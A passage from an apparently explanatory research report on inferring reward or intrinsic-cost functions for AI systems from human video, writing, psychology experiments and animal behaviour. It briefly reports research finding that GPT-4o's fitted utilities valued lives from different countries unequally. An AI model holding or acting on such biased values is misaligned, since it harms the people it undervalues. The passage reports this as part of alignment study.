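The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Yuheng and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saw the reference frames and the other two had only the instruction. But the reference frames don't explain the whole lead. When Liu and colleagues trained the same network on elapsed time and gave it the same frames, it averaged 58.5%. GPT-6 Astra almost matched Yuheng without special training for the task, so judging progress on short manipulation tasks is becoming an ordinary ability of general-purpose models.

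### Where the goal comes from

In each of these methods, a person specifies what counts as success or the method assumes it. XIRL takes the end of each video as the goal, VIP takes an image, VIPER relies on the choice of experts, and the vision-language models take an instruction. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the goal, whether language, an image or a program, as an input to a progress model.

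RoboReward makes failures by changing the sentence that accompanies a video, so the same video can get a high or a low score. Film of the woman cooking would score highly for "make dinner" and poorly for "clean the kitchen". It would also get partial credit for "burn the onions", and nothing leads the model to treat that as a stranger goal than making dinner. The scores contain no information about why she is making dinner or whether she enjoys it.

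The user also sets the size of the reward. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a robot closes a drawer, and the middle reference frame is labelled as 20% of the task. Yuheng gives the matching moment 20.3%. When the user relabels the same frame as 60%, the score for that moment becomes 59.9%. This lets an engineer emphasise one stage of a task, but it doesn't show how much a person values each stage, because the user has to supply those weights.

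Human video can still show a model what the stages of a job look like, independently of the body that does it. Yuheng used one film of a hand putting a cucumber in a crate, with four frames marked 0%, 33%, 66% and 100%, to score two robots with very different hands. A successful attempt reached 97.6% on one robot and 90.1% on the other. In a failed attempt, the score climbed to 42.3% while the robot held the cucumber, then fell to 1.1% after the robot dropped it.

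Progress of this sort is closer to a value function than to a reward, so in LeCun's design it would belong in the trainable critic. Liu and colleagues suggest using Yuheng's score as the potential in reward shaping, with a separate bonus for completing the task. This shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the bonus alone determines the robot's goal, and the engineer decides what earns the bonus.

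Success in training a robot does not show that a model has learned anything deeper than progress. Zhang and colleagues warn that better robot performance is not enough to show that a reward measures even progress faithfully, because exploration, policy design and the environment also affect performance.

An engineer could try to use the goals themselves as evidence. A program that split a year of video into tasks and recorded how each one ended would find that many end with someone eating, getting warm or sitting with friends. We could learn more about human drives from that list than from any progress score. But inferring the drives from the list is IRL again, applied to whole tasks instead of single actions, and it has the same ambiguities.

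### Reading feelings from video

Video also shows how people react to what happens to them. When the woman touches a hot pan, she grimaces, whether or not she planned the evening well. Inferring reward from her choices requires accounting for how she plans, including her mistakes, whereas a grimace may be a more direct sign of pain. If a model could recognise such reactions, it might estimate how bad a situation is without explaining anyone's choices.

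Commenters on *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* discussed this idea in 2023. In the post, Byrnes had guessed at how an engineer might build LeCun's social drives. People would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans feel joy or whether a human is in pain. The engineer would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

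The commenter Peter McCluskey asked why LeCun would rely on human ratings. McCluskey would mainly use self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. He imagined a model trained to predict both text and the next frame of video, using all available video with realistic body language. Users would then ask it to rate how good or bad a person would feel in a given situation. McCluskey said he hadn't thought this out carefully and it didn't seem sufficient for a safe result.

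Byrnes replied that nobody can ask a next-frame predictor how a person would feel, because it only predicts the next frame. Chatbots can answer questions because, after they have learned to predict text, their developers train them further, partly on human-written examples and ratings. Another commenter suggested training a simple classifier to map the video model's embeddings to feelings, using a modest number of videos labelled with those feelings. Byrnes agreed that this would work as engineering. He considered it a standard version of his own scheme, since it still depends on labels, and said that the hard problems were elsewhere.

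The progress models give some idea of how well the repair would work. Liu and colleagues tested a version of Yuheng in which they trained only a small final network and left the large vision-language model unchanged. It scored 57.1% on average, compared with 75.7% when they also adjusted part of the large model. So general-purpose embeddings contain some of the necessary information, but a small classifier doesn't extract it all. Progress is also easier to judge than feelings, because anyone can see whether a cup has reached the other side of a table. Byrnes's practical objection no longer holds, because vision-language models now accept video and answer questions about it. But the accuracy of their answers about feelings depends on how closely feelings and appearances are connected.

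Facial movements are only loosely connected to emotions. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that people express the same emotion in different ways across cultures and situations, and that one facial movement can go with several emotions or with none. Angry adults in the studies they reviewed scowled in only about 30% of cases. People also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache.

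Suppose a man is angry 5% of the time, and scowls 30% of the time when angry and 10% of the time otherwise. In 1,000 moments, he scowls about 15 times in anger and 95 times for other reasons. If a classifier labelled every scowl as anger, about 14% of those labels would be correct, and it would miss 35 of his 50 angry moments. The 5% and 10% are invented, but any fairly rare feeling with a common outward sign causes the same problem.

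Context and posture help show what people feel. Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point (*Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, 2012). Viewers who saw only the faces couldn't tell the winners from the losers, but those who saw only the bodies could. This supports McCluskey's emphasis on body language, and a model that watches a whole scene should do better than one that sees only faces. The result for faces is less encouraging, because intense feelings matter most for a cost function.

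It is also hard to decide what should count as a correct answer for an AI model. The human labels in AffectNet, a widely used collection of about a million face images from the web, come from annotators who looked at the pictures. Two annotators who labelled the same images agreed on about 61% of them. A model that scores well on such data has learned what an onlooker would say, and an onlooker may mistake a polite smile for happiness. More video won't correct this if the same kind of onlooker labels it. Labels from the people in the video would be better evidence, though people sometimes misreport their feelings, and old recordings rarely come with such reports.

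Even a model that always read feelings correctly could not separate innate reward from learned values by doing so. LeCun suggests, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, that pain, pleasure and hunger may come from brain structures like the intrinsic cost, while fear and elation may come from structures like the critic, which anticipate outcomes. For example, a man who beams at his payslip is showing anticipatory elation, because he has learned what wages are good for.

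## What reward can be extracted from human writing?

The hungry woman texts a friend: "Starving. Made pasta, burnt my thumb, worth it." This message is evidence in three ways. Typing it is behaviour, because she chose these words over others she could have sent. "Made pasta, burnt my thumb" is a report of what she did and what happened to her. "Worth it" is a value judgment, in which she says that dinner with a burn was better than no dinner.

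The message includes information that a camera in her kitchen would miss. She says how hungry she was, which an IRL algorithm needs as part of the state, and how the evening compared with the alternative. But she chose what to mention, and her friend can't check whether she was really starving.

### Writing as behaviour

A language model learns to predict text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To apply IRL, we can treat the text so far as the state s and the next token as the action a. Adding the token gives the next state s′. This avoids several difficulties that IRL has with kitchens, because the text records every state and action, and the observer knows exactly which state each action leads to.

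At each step the model computes a score f(s, a), called a *logit*, for every possible token. It turns the logits into probabilities with the noisy-choice formula:

π(a|s) = exp(f(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(f(s, b)/α)

The sum runs over all tokens b, and α is the temperature. Training adjusts the logits to make the tokens people wrote as probable as possible.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, prove that this training already solves an IRL problem. The IRL method in question is inverse soft Q-learning, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021. It assumes that people are noisily rational and looks for a function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a, with a bonus for keeping behaviour varied. The best Q is the one that maximises the average, over all the recorded actions, of

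Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α)

The log-probability that a noisily rational person with this Q takes action a is (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α, where V(s) is the value of the state. Finding the best Q is therefore the same as finding the best next-token predictor, and the logits of a trained language model are a solution.

The reward then follows by subtraction. Q(s, a) is the reward for the present step plus the value of the next state, so the reward is Q(s, a) − V(s′). This step is the *inverse soft Bellman operator*. Since Q(s, a) equals α log π(a|s) + V(s), we get

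r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

This is Cao and colleagues' formula without discounting and with a certain next state. The V terms are reward shaping, so over a whole reply they cancel except at the two ends. The value after the last token is zero, which leaves

total reward = α log π(reply | prompt) + V(prompt)

Li, Xu and colleagues call this the *endogenous reward*. At a temperature of 1, it is the log-probability of the reply plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Suppose people answer "How are you?" with "I'm fine" 20% of the time and with "My back hurts" 0.2% of the time. "I'm fine" then earns ln 100, or about 4.6, more than "My back hurts", even if the writer's back does hurt. The recovered reward favours what people tend to write, much as VIPER's reward for video favours common frames.

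Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had already connected language modelling to inverse soft Q-learning in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They rewrote the method as next-token prediction with an extra term, and found that it kept a model's writing more varied during fine-tuning. Li, Xu and colleagues add that a reward can be extracted from an ordinary language model without further training.

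### A constant that the text does not determine

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the endogenous reward to train models to reason. They argue that the reward recovered from a language model is unique, although in general many rewards explain the same behaviour. In their view, the requirement that the model's probabilities add up to 1 at every step fixes V(s) and so rules out the other rewards.

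We can test this by adding a constant c to all the logits in one state. This multiplies every exponential in the formula for π, and their sum, by the same factor, so the probabilities and the model's training score don't change. But V(s) rises by c, so the reward for the token that leads into this state falls by c, and the reward for each token that can follow rises by c.

Suppose the prompt is "After my shift I was" and the model gives "hungry" a probability of 0.8, followed by a full stop with a probability of 0.5. If V is zero everywhere and the temperature is 1, the two tokens have rewards of −0.2 and −0.7. Adding 3 to every logit in the state after "hungry" changes these rewards to −3.2 and +2.3. The total is still −0.9 and the model's predictions are the same, but the penalty for writing "hungry" has grown from 0.2 to 3.2.

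So the claim of uniqueness is wrong, because the constraint determines V only once the logits are known, and the text doesn't determine the logits. Chen and colleagues also describe their reward as the smallest one that fits the data. Choosing the smallest reward would give a single answer, as Ng and Russell's preference for simple rewards does, but their argument doesn't show that training produces logits with this property. A network's design may favour some constants over others, but that would be a fact about the network, not the people who wrote the text.

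Li, Xu and colleagues are more careful. They say that nobody could recover the true reward even with full knowledge of the writers' policy, and they only make claims about comparing replies to the same prompt, where V(prompt) cancels. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) found the same ambiguity when they applied IRL to language models trained to avoid toxic text. Their recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy, but more than one reward fit the models' behaviour.

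This restriction to a single prompt is a serious problem for an intrinsic cost, because the cost module has to compare situations, including how much worse a burn is than an hour of hunger. A prompt about a burn and a prompt about hunger each have their own V, and the text doesn't determine either one. An engineer could instead start from one prompt, such as "Today I", and compare "burnt my hand" with "missed lunch". That comparison would have a definite answer, but it would show which event people write about more often.

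### Does the recovered reward work?

The endogenous reward can still be useful for judging text. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two replies, the endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter model was correct 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on human preferences. Its accuracy was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code. On the hardest pairs it scored 49.4%, which is about chance.

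This result is weak evidence about raw internet text, because the model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so its log-probabilities partly reflect what they considered a good reply. Li, Xu and colleagues also departed from their formula on RM-Bench, where they gave each token 0.93 times the weight of the one before, down to a minimum of 0.03. The tenth token therefore counted about half as much as the first. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, so the benchmark score depends partly on constants that the theory does not determine. In the example above, adding 3 to the logits after "hungry" lowers the weighted total by 0.21 while the model's predictions stay the same.

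The reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. When Li, Xu and colleagues instructed the model to judge as an academic would, it chose the right reply to academic questions 76.9% of the time. With instructions for literature and art, its accuracy on the same questions fell to 32.0%. An adjustable judge can be useful, but LeCun's intrinsic cost has to be immutable, so it can't depend on instructions that anyone can rewrite.

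Li, Xu and colleagues also used the reward for training. They kept a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, to supply the reward, and trained the original with reinforcement learning. Its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. A possible explanation from their theory is that a model that imitates text one token at a time can make a small mistake, which puts it in an unfamiliar context where it makes more. The bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the reply's length, but only linearly for a model trained on the recovered reward. In the paper's sample problem, the original model drifts into writing Python code and never reaches an answer, while the trained model gives a short, correct solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding this kind of drift. Repeating the process would bring no further gain, because the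 trained model is already optimal for its own endogenous reward.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model further on examples of good replies, is also a special case of inverse soft Q-learning. A fine-tuned model therefore contains a reward for every token. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 100,000 examples, some written by other language models, and then trained each model on the reward recovered from it. GPT-4o compared the new replies with those of the fine-tuned model. In the table, 50% means no improvement.

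| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability alone | 49.8% | 46.4% | 44.5% | 40.3% |
| Relative log-probability, with the V terms | 58.8% | 59.3% | 53.9% | 51.8% |
| Relative log-probability, without them | 60.6% | 62.5% | 61.0% | 60.7% |

Using the log-probability alone as the reward made the models slightly worse because it favours short replies. A log-probability is never above zero, so extra tokens can't raise the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each score −6.9 in total, while a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score −10.5. To correct this, Li, Vu and colleagues subtracted the log-probability that the same model had given each token halfway through fine-tuning. This relative reward favours whatever the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning. It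 works well, but it depends on a reference point that the researchers chose, and the halfway point gave the best results.

Rewards made from log-probabilities also depend on wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared them with reward models that compute a score from the network's internal representation of a reply. The log-probability versions did worse when tested on paraphrased or translated replies, though they did as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code. The paper also shows that raising the log-probability reward of one reply can leave the reward of another with the same meaning unchanged, or lower it. The models learned from pairs of better and worse replies, so these results are related to the endogenous reward but don't test it directly. Still, an intrinsic cost would need to treat "I burnt my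 hand" and "my hand got burnt" alike.

Chen and colleagues concede that the endogenous reward measures how likely a piece of reasoning is, not whether it is sound. To address this, they sample 64 solutions to each problem and keep those whose final answer passes a check. With a 72-billion-parameter model, their full method solved 65.2% of the problems in MATH, a standard benchmark, compared with 53.9% for the plain endogenous reward. The check requires known correct answers, which exist for mathematics problems but not for questions such as how bad a burn is.

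### Reports of what people did

A novel or a court report describes what someone did but rarely lists everything they could have done instead. In psychology experiments the options are known, because they are part of the design. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, turned 160 experiments into text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In one task, the participant sees a tree with a certain number of leaves and branches, presses a key to plant or reject it, and finds out how many points that earned. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices in these transcripts, and called the result Centaur.

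Centaur predicts choices better than the specialised models that psychologists built for each type of experiment. On participants it had not seen in training, its average loss, the negative log-probability of the choice the person made, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.64 for the actual choice, and a loss of 0.56 to about 0.57. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and also when the researchers changed the story of a task from spaceships to magic carpets (0.51 against 0.61). In one study, participants had to predict how others would play four economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% of the time about artificial ones.

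Several groups have questioned what Centaur learned. Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of its advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices. If someone repeats their last key press 80% of the time, a model can predict the next one with 80% accuracy without knowing what the keys do. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models when Xie and Zhu removed the task. When they removed the history of choices, it did worse than those models on some other tasks.

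Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. They deleted the instructions in one version, replaced them with an order to output the letter J every time in another, and kept only the sequence of keys in a third. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two versions, although a model that obeyed the order would have predicted J throughout. With only the keys, it beat them on two of the four. It did best with the original text, so it makes some use of the task, but evidently less than its scores suggest.

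Other critics say that even good predictions would not make Centaur a theory of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that two systems can produce the same behaviour by different processes.

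Learning an intrinsic cost from Centaur would be hard even if the model predicted every choice perfectly. Centaur would then be a complete policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Inverse soft Q-learning would return a reward, but only for responses to the experiment's text, such as pressing J after reading about a certain tree. In many of these experiments, the researchers also supplied the goal by awarding points. The choices show how people learn and explore when they are trying to earn points, but not why they want them. A participant may want to be paid, to beat a friend or to get the task over with.

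Centaur might be more useful as a stand-in for people in new experiments. Amin and Singh showed that an observer can learn more about a reward by changing the environment, but doing this with real participants is slow and expensive. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice by running experiments on 25 simulated participants at a time, and the paper reports that such theories can generalise to humans. However, changing the task only helps if the simulated participants respond to the change, and Liu and Ding's results make that doubtful for unusual tasks.

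*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a model that draws on the records of 288,307 people and on 78 social science experiments. Chiron reduced the error in predicted effect sizes by 82–94%. It also learned from 99,953 psychological assessments, and its measurements of personality and similar traits agree more closely with people's descriptions of themselves. Those descriptions could help explain people's choices, but they describe adults, including the values those adults have learned.

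### Statements about what is better

When the woman writes "worth it", she compares two whole evenings. Log-probabilities leave this kind of comparison between situations undetermined. Comparisons are also among the most informative data in Skalse and colleagues' catalogue, so a collection of statements like hers looks promising.

The best-known early collection is the ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. For the part about well-being, people ranked short scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. A language model then learned a utility U for each scenario:

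P(A is more pleasant than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(B) − U(A)))

This is noisy rationality with a temperature of 1, applied to judgements instead of actions. If "I cooked dinner" has a utility of 1 and "I cooked dinner and burnt my thumb" has −1, the model predicts that the first will be judged more pleasant 88% of the time. The best model of the time ranked about 82% of ordinary test pairs correctly and about 67% of a harder set. Today's models would surely do much better, but U would still estimate how pleasant a reader thinks something would be for someone else. A pay rise and a warm bath both get high scores, and the scores don't show that the appeal of a pay rise depends on having learned about money.

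*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, fitted utilities to the choices of language models. The researchers described two outcomes, asked a model which one it preferred, and repeated this for many pairs, in both orders. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and chose the values that best explained the answers:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

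Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average for x is 1 higher and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Larger models' answers fitted a single utility function better. Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's, for example, were different for the lives of people from different countries.

Mazeika and colleagues mostly studied chatbots, which developers had trained further after the models learned to predict human writing. A chatbot's utilities therefore mix what people wrote with what its developers rewarded, in unknown proportions, so we can't assume they summarise ours. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites evidence that this later training makes models match human behaviour less well, across model families and sizes, and so starts from models without it.

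The answers also depend on how researchers ask. A forced choice between two outcomes makes a model pick one even if it has no real preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the cultural preferences language models express often changed with the format of the question. If a small change of format can reverse a preference, the fitted utility depends on the questionnaire as well as the model.

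One experiment in 2024 came closer to an intrinsic cost. Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues told language models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, and added that the highest-scoring option would cause them pain. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was intense enough, while others avoided pain at any stated intensity. The models had no bodies, so they must have learned these trade-offs in training, from text or from their developers. Text evidently contains the idea that avoiding severe pain is worth a sacrifice, but the disagreement between models suggests that it doesn't contain an agreed view of how large the sacrifice should be.

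### What people leave out

People write about what seems worth telling, so how often text mentions an action is a poor guide to how often people do it. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme pointed out in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) that "murdered" is far more common in a large body of text than "exhaled", though everyone exhales thousands of times a day.

This affects the endogenous reward directly, because that reward is the logarithm of a frequency. Suppose a woman is hungry 1,000 times a year and writes about it once in every 500 times, while she burns herself four times a year and writes about half of those burns. She then writes about each twice a year, so a language model trained on her messages would assign them equal probability, although she was hungry 250 times as often. At a temperature of 1, this shifts the reward for one relative to the other by ln 250,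 or about 5.5. More messages would not reduce the error. Researchers could correct it if they knew how often each kind of event goes unmentioned, but they can't learn that from the messages.

Statements of value have a similar problem. The woman is more likely to write "worth it" when the evening was a surprise or makes a good story. She doesn't write that sitting down was better than standing for another hour, because her friend already knows that. People therefore have little reason to write down the comparisons that nearly everyone would make in the same way, though these are good candidates for innate reward. Textbooks and medical records fill some of the gaps, but they usually describe pain in words or on a scale from 0 to 10, and one person's 7 may be another person's 4.

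Collections of experiments are selective too. Binz and colleagues say their data lean heavily towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. They also left out experiments they couldn't express in words without losing much information. An experiment with electric shocks or sips of sugar water would lose a lot, since a transcript can record that a shock occurred but not how it felt.

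Writers also have years of learned values by the time they can write. Newborn babies have hardly any, so their behaviour should be much better evidence of innate reward, but they write nothing. Their parents write about them, and when a parent notes that the baby cried because she was hungry, the hunger is the parent's guess.

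## Which human or animal drives have been recovered from behaviour so far?

Animals can't say that they are hungry, but researchers can control which animals get fed. If an algorithm infers different rewards from fed and hungry animals, and the difference makes sense, those rewards probably reflect a real drive. Old home videos and novels don't allow this controlled test, so animal studies provide the best evidence so far that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can find a drive.

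### Temperature-seeking in worms

The roundworm *C. elegans* behaves as if it remembers the temperature at which it was kept. It later heads for that temperature if it had plenty of food there, and avoids it if it starved. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, used IRL to find out what the worms respond to as they move. The researchers kept worms at 20°C with or without food, then put 80 to 150 at a time in the middle of a plate without food that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour.

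The state consisted of the temperature T and how fast it was changing, dT. It left out the worm's position, which a worm has no way of knowing. The planner assumes that a worm tends to keep going in the same direction and that changing course takes effort. If p(s′|s) is the probability of drifting from state s to state s′ without any effort, the worm's behaviour is

π(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

where v is the value function. Suppose that a drifting worm would be equally likely to get warmer or cooler, but real worms get warmer 60% of the time. The warmer state is then worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, more than the cooler one. The rewards follow from the values:

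r(s) = v(s) − ln Σ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

This gives a single reward function only because the model assumes that reward depends on the state alone and that effort has a particular kind of cost.

Fed worms valued a steady 20°C most. They favoured warming below 20°C and cooling above it, so they used both the temperature and its rate of change. Starved worms used only the temperature, and valued 20°C less than the temperatures around it. Both groups also tended to move along lines of constant temperature.

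Yamaguchi and colleagues checked these results in several ways. A model with both T and dT predicted new data from fed worms better than a model with T alone. When they ran the algorithm on 1,000 shuffled versions of the temperature records, the two patterns they had found in fed worms were much weaker. They also bred worms without AFD neurons, sensory neurons that earlier work had shown respond to changes in temperature. In these worms, the inferred preference for warming or cooling disappeared, and the worms headed for the cold. This is good independent evidence, because the algorithm used only the worms' movements and had no information about which neurons were missing.

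But Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that fed worms head for 20°C because they have learned to associate it with food, and that moving along lines of constant temperature may be innate, though they tested neither idea. The food that presumably gave 20°C its value doesn't appear in the recovered reward function, because there was no food on the plate.

### Mice whose goals change

A fixed reward for each place can't explain why a thirsty mouse heads for water, drinks, and then does something else. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) therefore lets the reward change over time. It uses recordings by Rosenberg and colleagues of mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. Ten of the mice had restricted access to water outside the labyrinth and a water port at the end of one passage inside it. The other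 ten were not short of water and had no port.

The reward of place s at time t is a weighted sum of a few maps:

r(s, t) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each map u gives every place a fixed reward, and the maps' weights α change with time. Suppose one map has a 1 at the water port and another has a 1 at the entrance, which leads home. With weights of 3 and 1, the port is worth 3 and the entrance is worth 1. If the weights drift to 1 and 3, the mouse should turn round and head for the entrance.

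The algorithm starts with random maps and weights. It adjusts the maps to make the observed moves as probable as possible for a noisily rational mouse, then adjusts the weights with the maps fixed, and repeats both steps until nothing improves. A penalty on sudden changes keeps the weights smooth, since thirst and tiredness change slowly compared with individual moves. Using maps also greatly reduces the data needed, because two maps and their weights over 20 time steps take only 294 numbers, while a separate reward for every place at each step would take 2,540.

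For the thirsty mice, the algorithm found a water map and a home map. The water port had the highest reward for about the first six seconds of a run, and home did after that. For the other mice, it found a home map and one that Ashwood and colleagues call "explore". The place where the port would have been was worth no more to these mice than an average place. The comparison between the two groups is convincing because the algorithm had no information about where the water was or which mice were thirsty. The model also predicted new runs much better than IRL methods with a fixed reward.

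The explore map is harder to interpret. It has a very low reward at home, a very high one at a place near home, and moderate rewards at many other places. A mouse with these rewards would leave home, but it would enjoy each place as much on the hundredth visit as on the first, which doesn't sound like curiosity. Ashwood and colleagues also fitted the model to about 200 runs that a clustering program had selected for their similarity, so the model may have missed less regular kinds of exploration.

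*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaced the smooth drift with sudden switches between reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a method called SWIRL. In SWIRL, the mouse is always in one of a few hidden modes, each with its own reward function, and its chance of changing mode depends on where it is.

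SWIRL estimates both the modes and the rewards by alternating between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation. It first uses its current reward functions to estimate how probable each mode was at each moment. Suppose a mouse that wants water would turn left 80% of the time, a mouse that wants to go home would do so 20% of the time, and the two modes were equally likely beforehand. If the mouse turns left, that move alone implies an 80% probability that it wanted water. The algorithm then refits the rewards, giving this turn a weight of 0.8 for the water mode and 0.2 for the home mode.

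The reward can also depend on where the mouse was a moment earlier, because the algorithm treats the last two locations as one state. Ke and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent whose true rewards they knew. Only the version with both location-dependent switching and this short history recovered the rewards accurately.

Ke and colleagues then applied the method to 238 recordings of the thirsty mice, each 500 steps long, and found water, home and explore modes. In the explore mode, the reward was 0.7 for arriving at the water port, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. They point out that the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse had good reason to leave after drinking.

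So the mice may not have enjoyed leaving. A mouse that wants only water would also leave a dry port, but the model's state doesn't include whether the port is dry, so the algorithm can only account for the departure with a reward. The weights may change for a similar reason, because the state doesn't include thirst either. If it included the mouse's thirst and the port's timer, a single fixed reward function might explain much of the same behaviour. LeCun's intrinsic cost would be a fixed function of this kind, with the agent's energy reserves as an input. A robot given the mouse's modes would change goals as the mouse does, but without thirst causing the changes.

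Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering around an empty arena, where the "states" were nine kinds of movement, such as sniffing and grooming. Adding history made predictions worse, perhaps because the researchers had merged repeated movements. The inferred rewards correlated with the mice's dopamine levels at between 0.04 and 0.48, depending on the mode, and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 on data from the same experiment. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) continues the work on switching goals.

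### Curiosity and the wish for options

In the maze studies, the algorithm worked out the reward maps itself. Researchers who study human curiosity usually instead write down a few things a curious person might want and test which fits people's behaviour. One candidate is *empowerment*, the drive to gain influence over what happens next and keep options open.

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two at a time to discover up to 720 other elements. For example, life and clay make a human. The game gives no external reward, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce an element.

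In this study, an element's empowerment is the number of further elements it can lead to. A human leads to 83, but an alien leads only to a UFO. Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate how likely a combination is to work and what it would make, partly from the meanings of the words. If a combination has a 50% chance of making a human and otherwise fails, its empowerment is 0.5 × 83 = 41.5. The main rival was uncertainty, a preference for elements that the player has rarely used:

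U = √(ln T / (t + 1))

T is the number of combinations tried so far, and t is the number of times the player has used the element. After 100 combinations, an unused element scores 2.15 and one used eight times scores 0.72.

The researchers compared each combination a player tried with a random available one, and estimated how much weight players gave to each factor. This amounts to assuming that players are noisily rational, consider only the current move, and have a reward that is a weighted sum of the factors. The researchers also ran two smaller versions of the game that shared the same rules for which elements combine to make which others. Tiny Alchemy kept the familiar elements, while Tiny Pixels replaced them with scrambled pictures and made-up names.

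| | Little Alchemy 2 | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 29,493 | 97 | 98 |
| Average number of attempts | 158 | 466 | 159 |
| Weight on empowerment | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight on uncertainty | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Brändle and colleagues conclude that people have a drive for empowerment and use their knowledge of the world to pursue it. Players were also more likely to continue after discovering an empowering element. In Tiny Pixels, players who couldn't recognise a human had no way to tell that it would be useful, so the result there doesn't show that the drive went away. Players also had a strong habit of choosing elements they had just used, with a weight of 1.76, though this was partly because unsuccessful elements stayed on the screen. Empowerment still had a weight of about 0.40 when the model included this preference.

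However, players could behave in this way without wanting empowerment for its own sake. Suppose a player's only reward is 1 point for each new element. Making a human or an alien earns 1 point immediately, but the human can lead to up to 83 more points and the alien to only one. A player who plans ahead will choose the human. Empowerment would then be part of the player's value function, which LeCun would assign to the critic. To check whether players cared only about making the next combination work, the researchers compared successful combinations with other successful ones, and failures with other failures. Empowerment still predicted choices, with a weight of 0.08, so players consider more than the next discovery, but a player who plans ahead only to earn points would do so too.

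Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared adults, children and artificial agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. People played for up to 20 minutes without a score or any instructions about the goal. The researchers calculated three quantities from the records:

- *Entropy* measures how varied a player's experience is. Someone who spends equal time in four states has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Someone who spends 97% of the time in one state and 1% in each of the others has 0.17.
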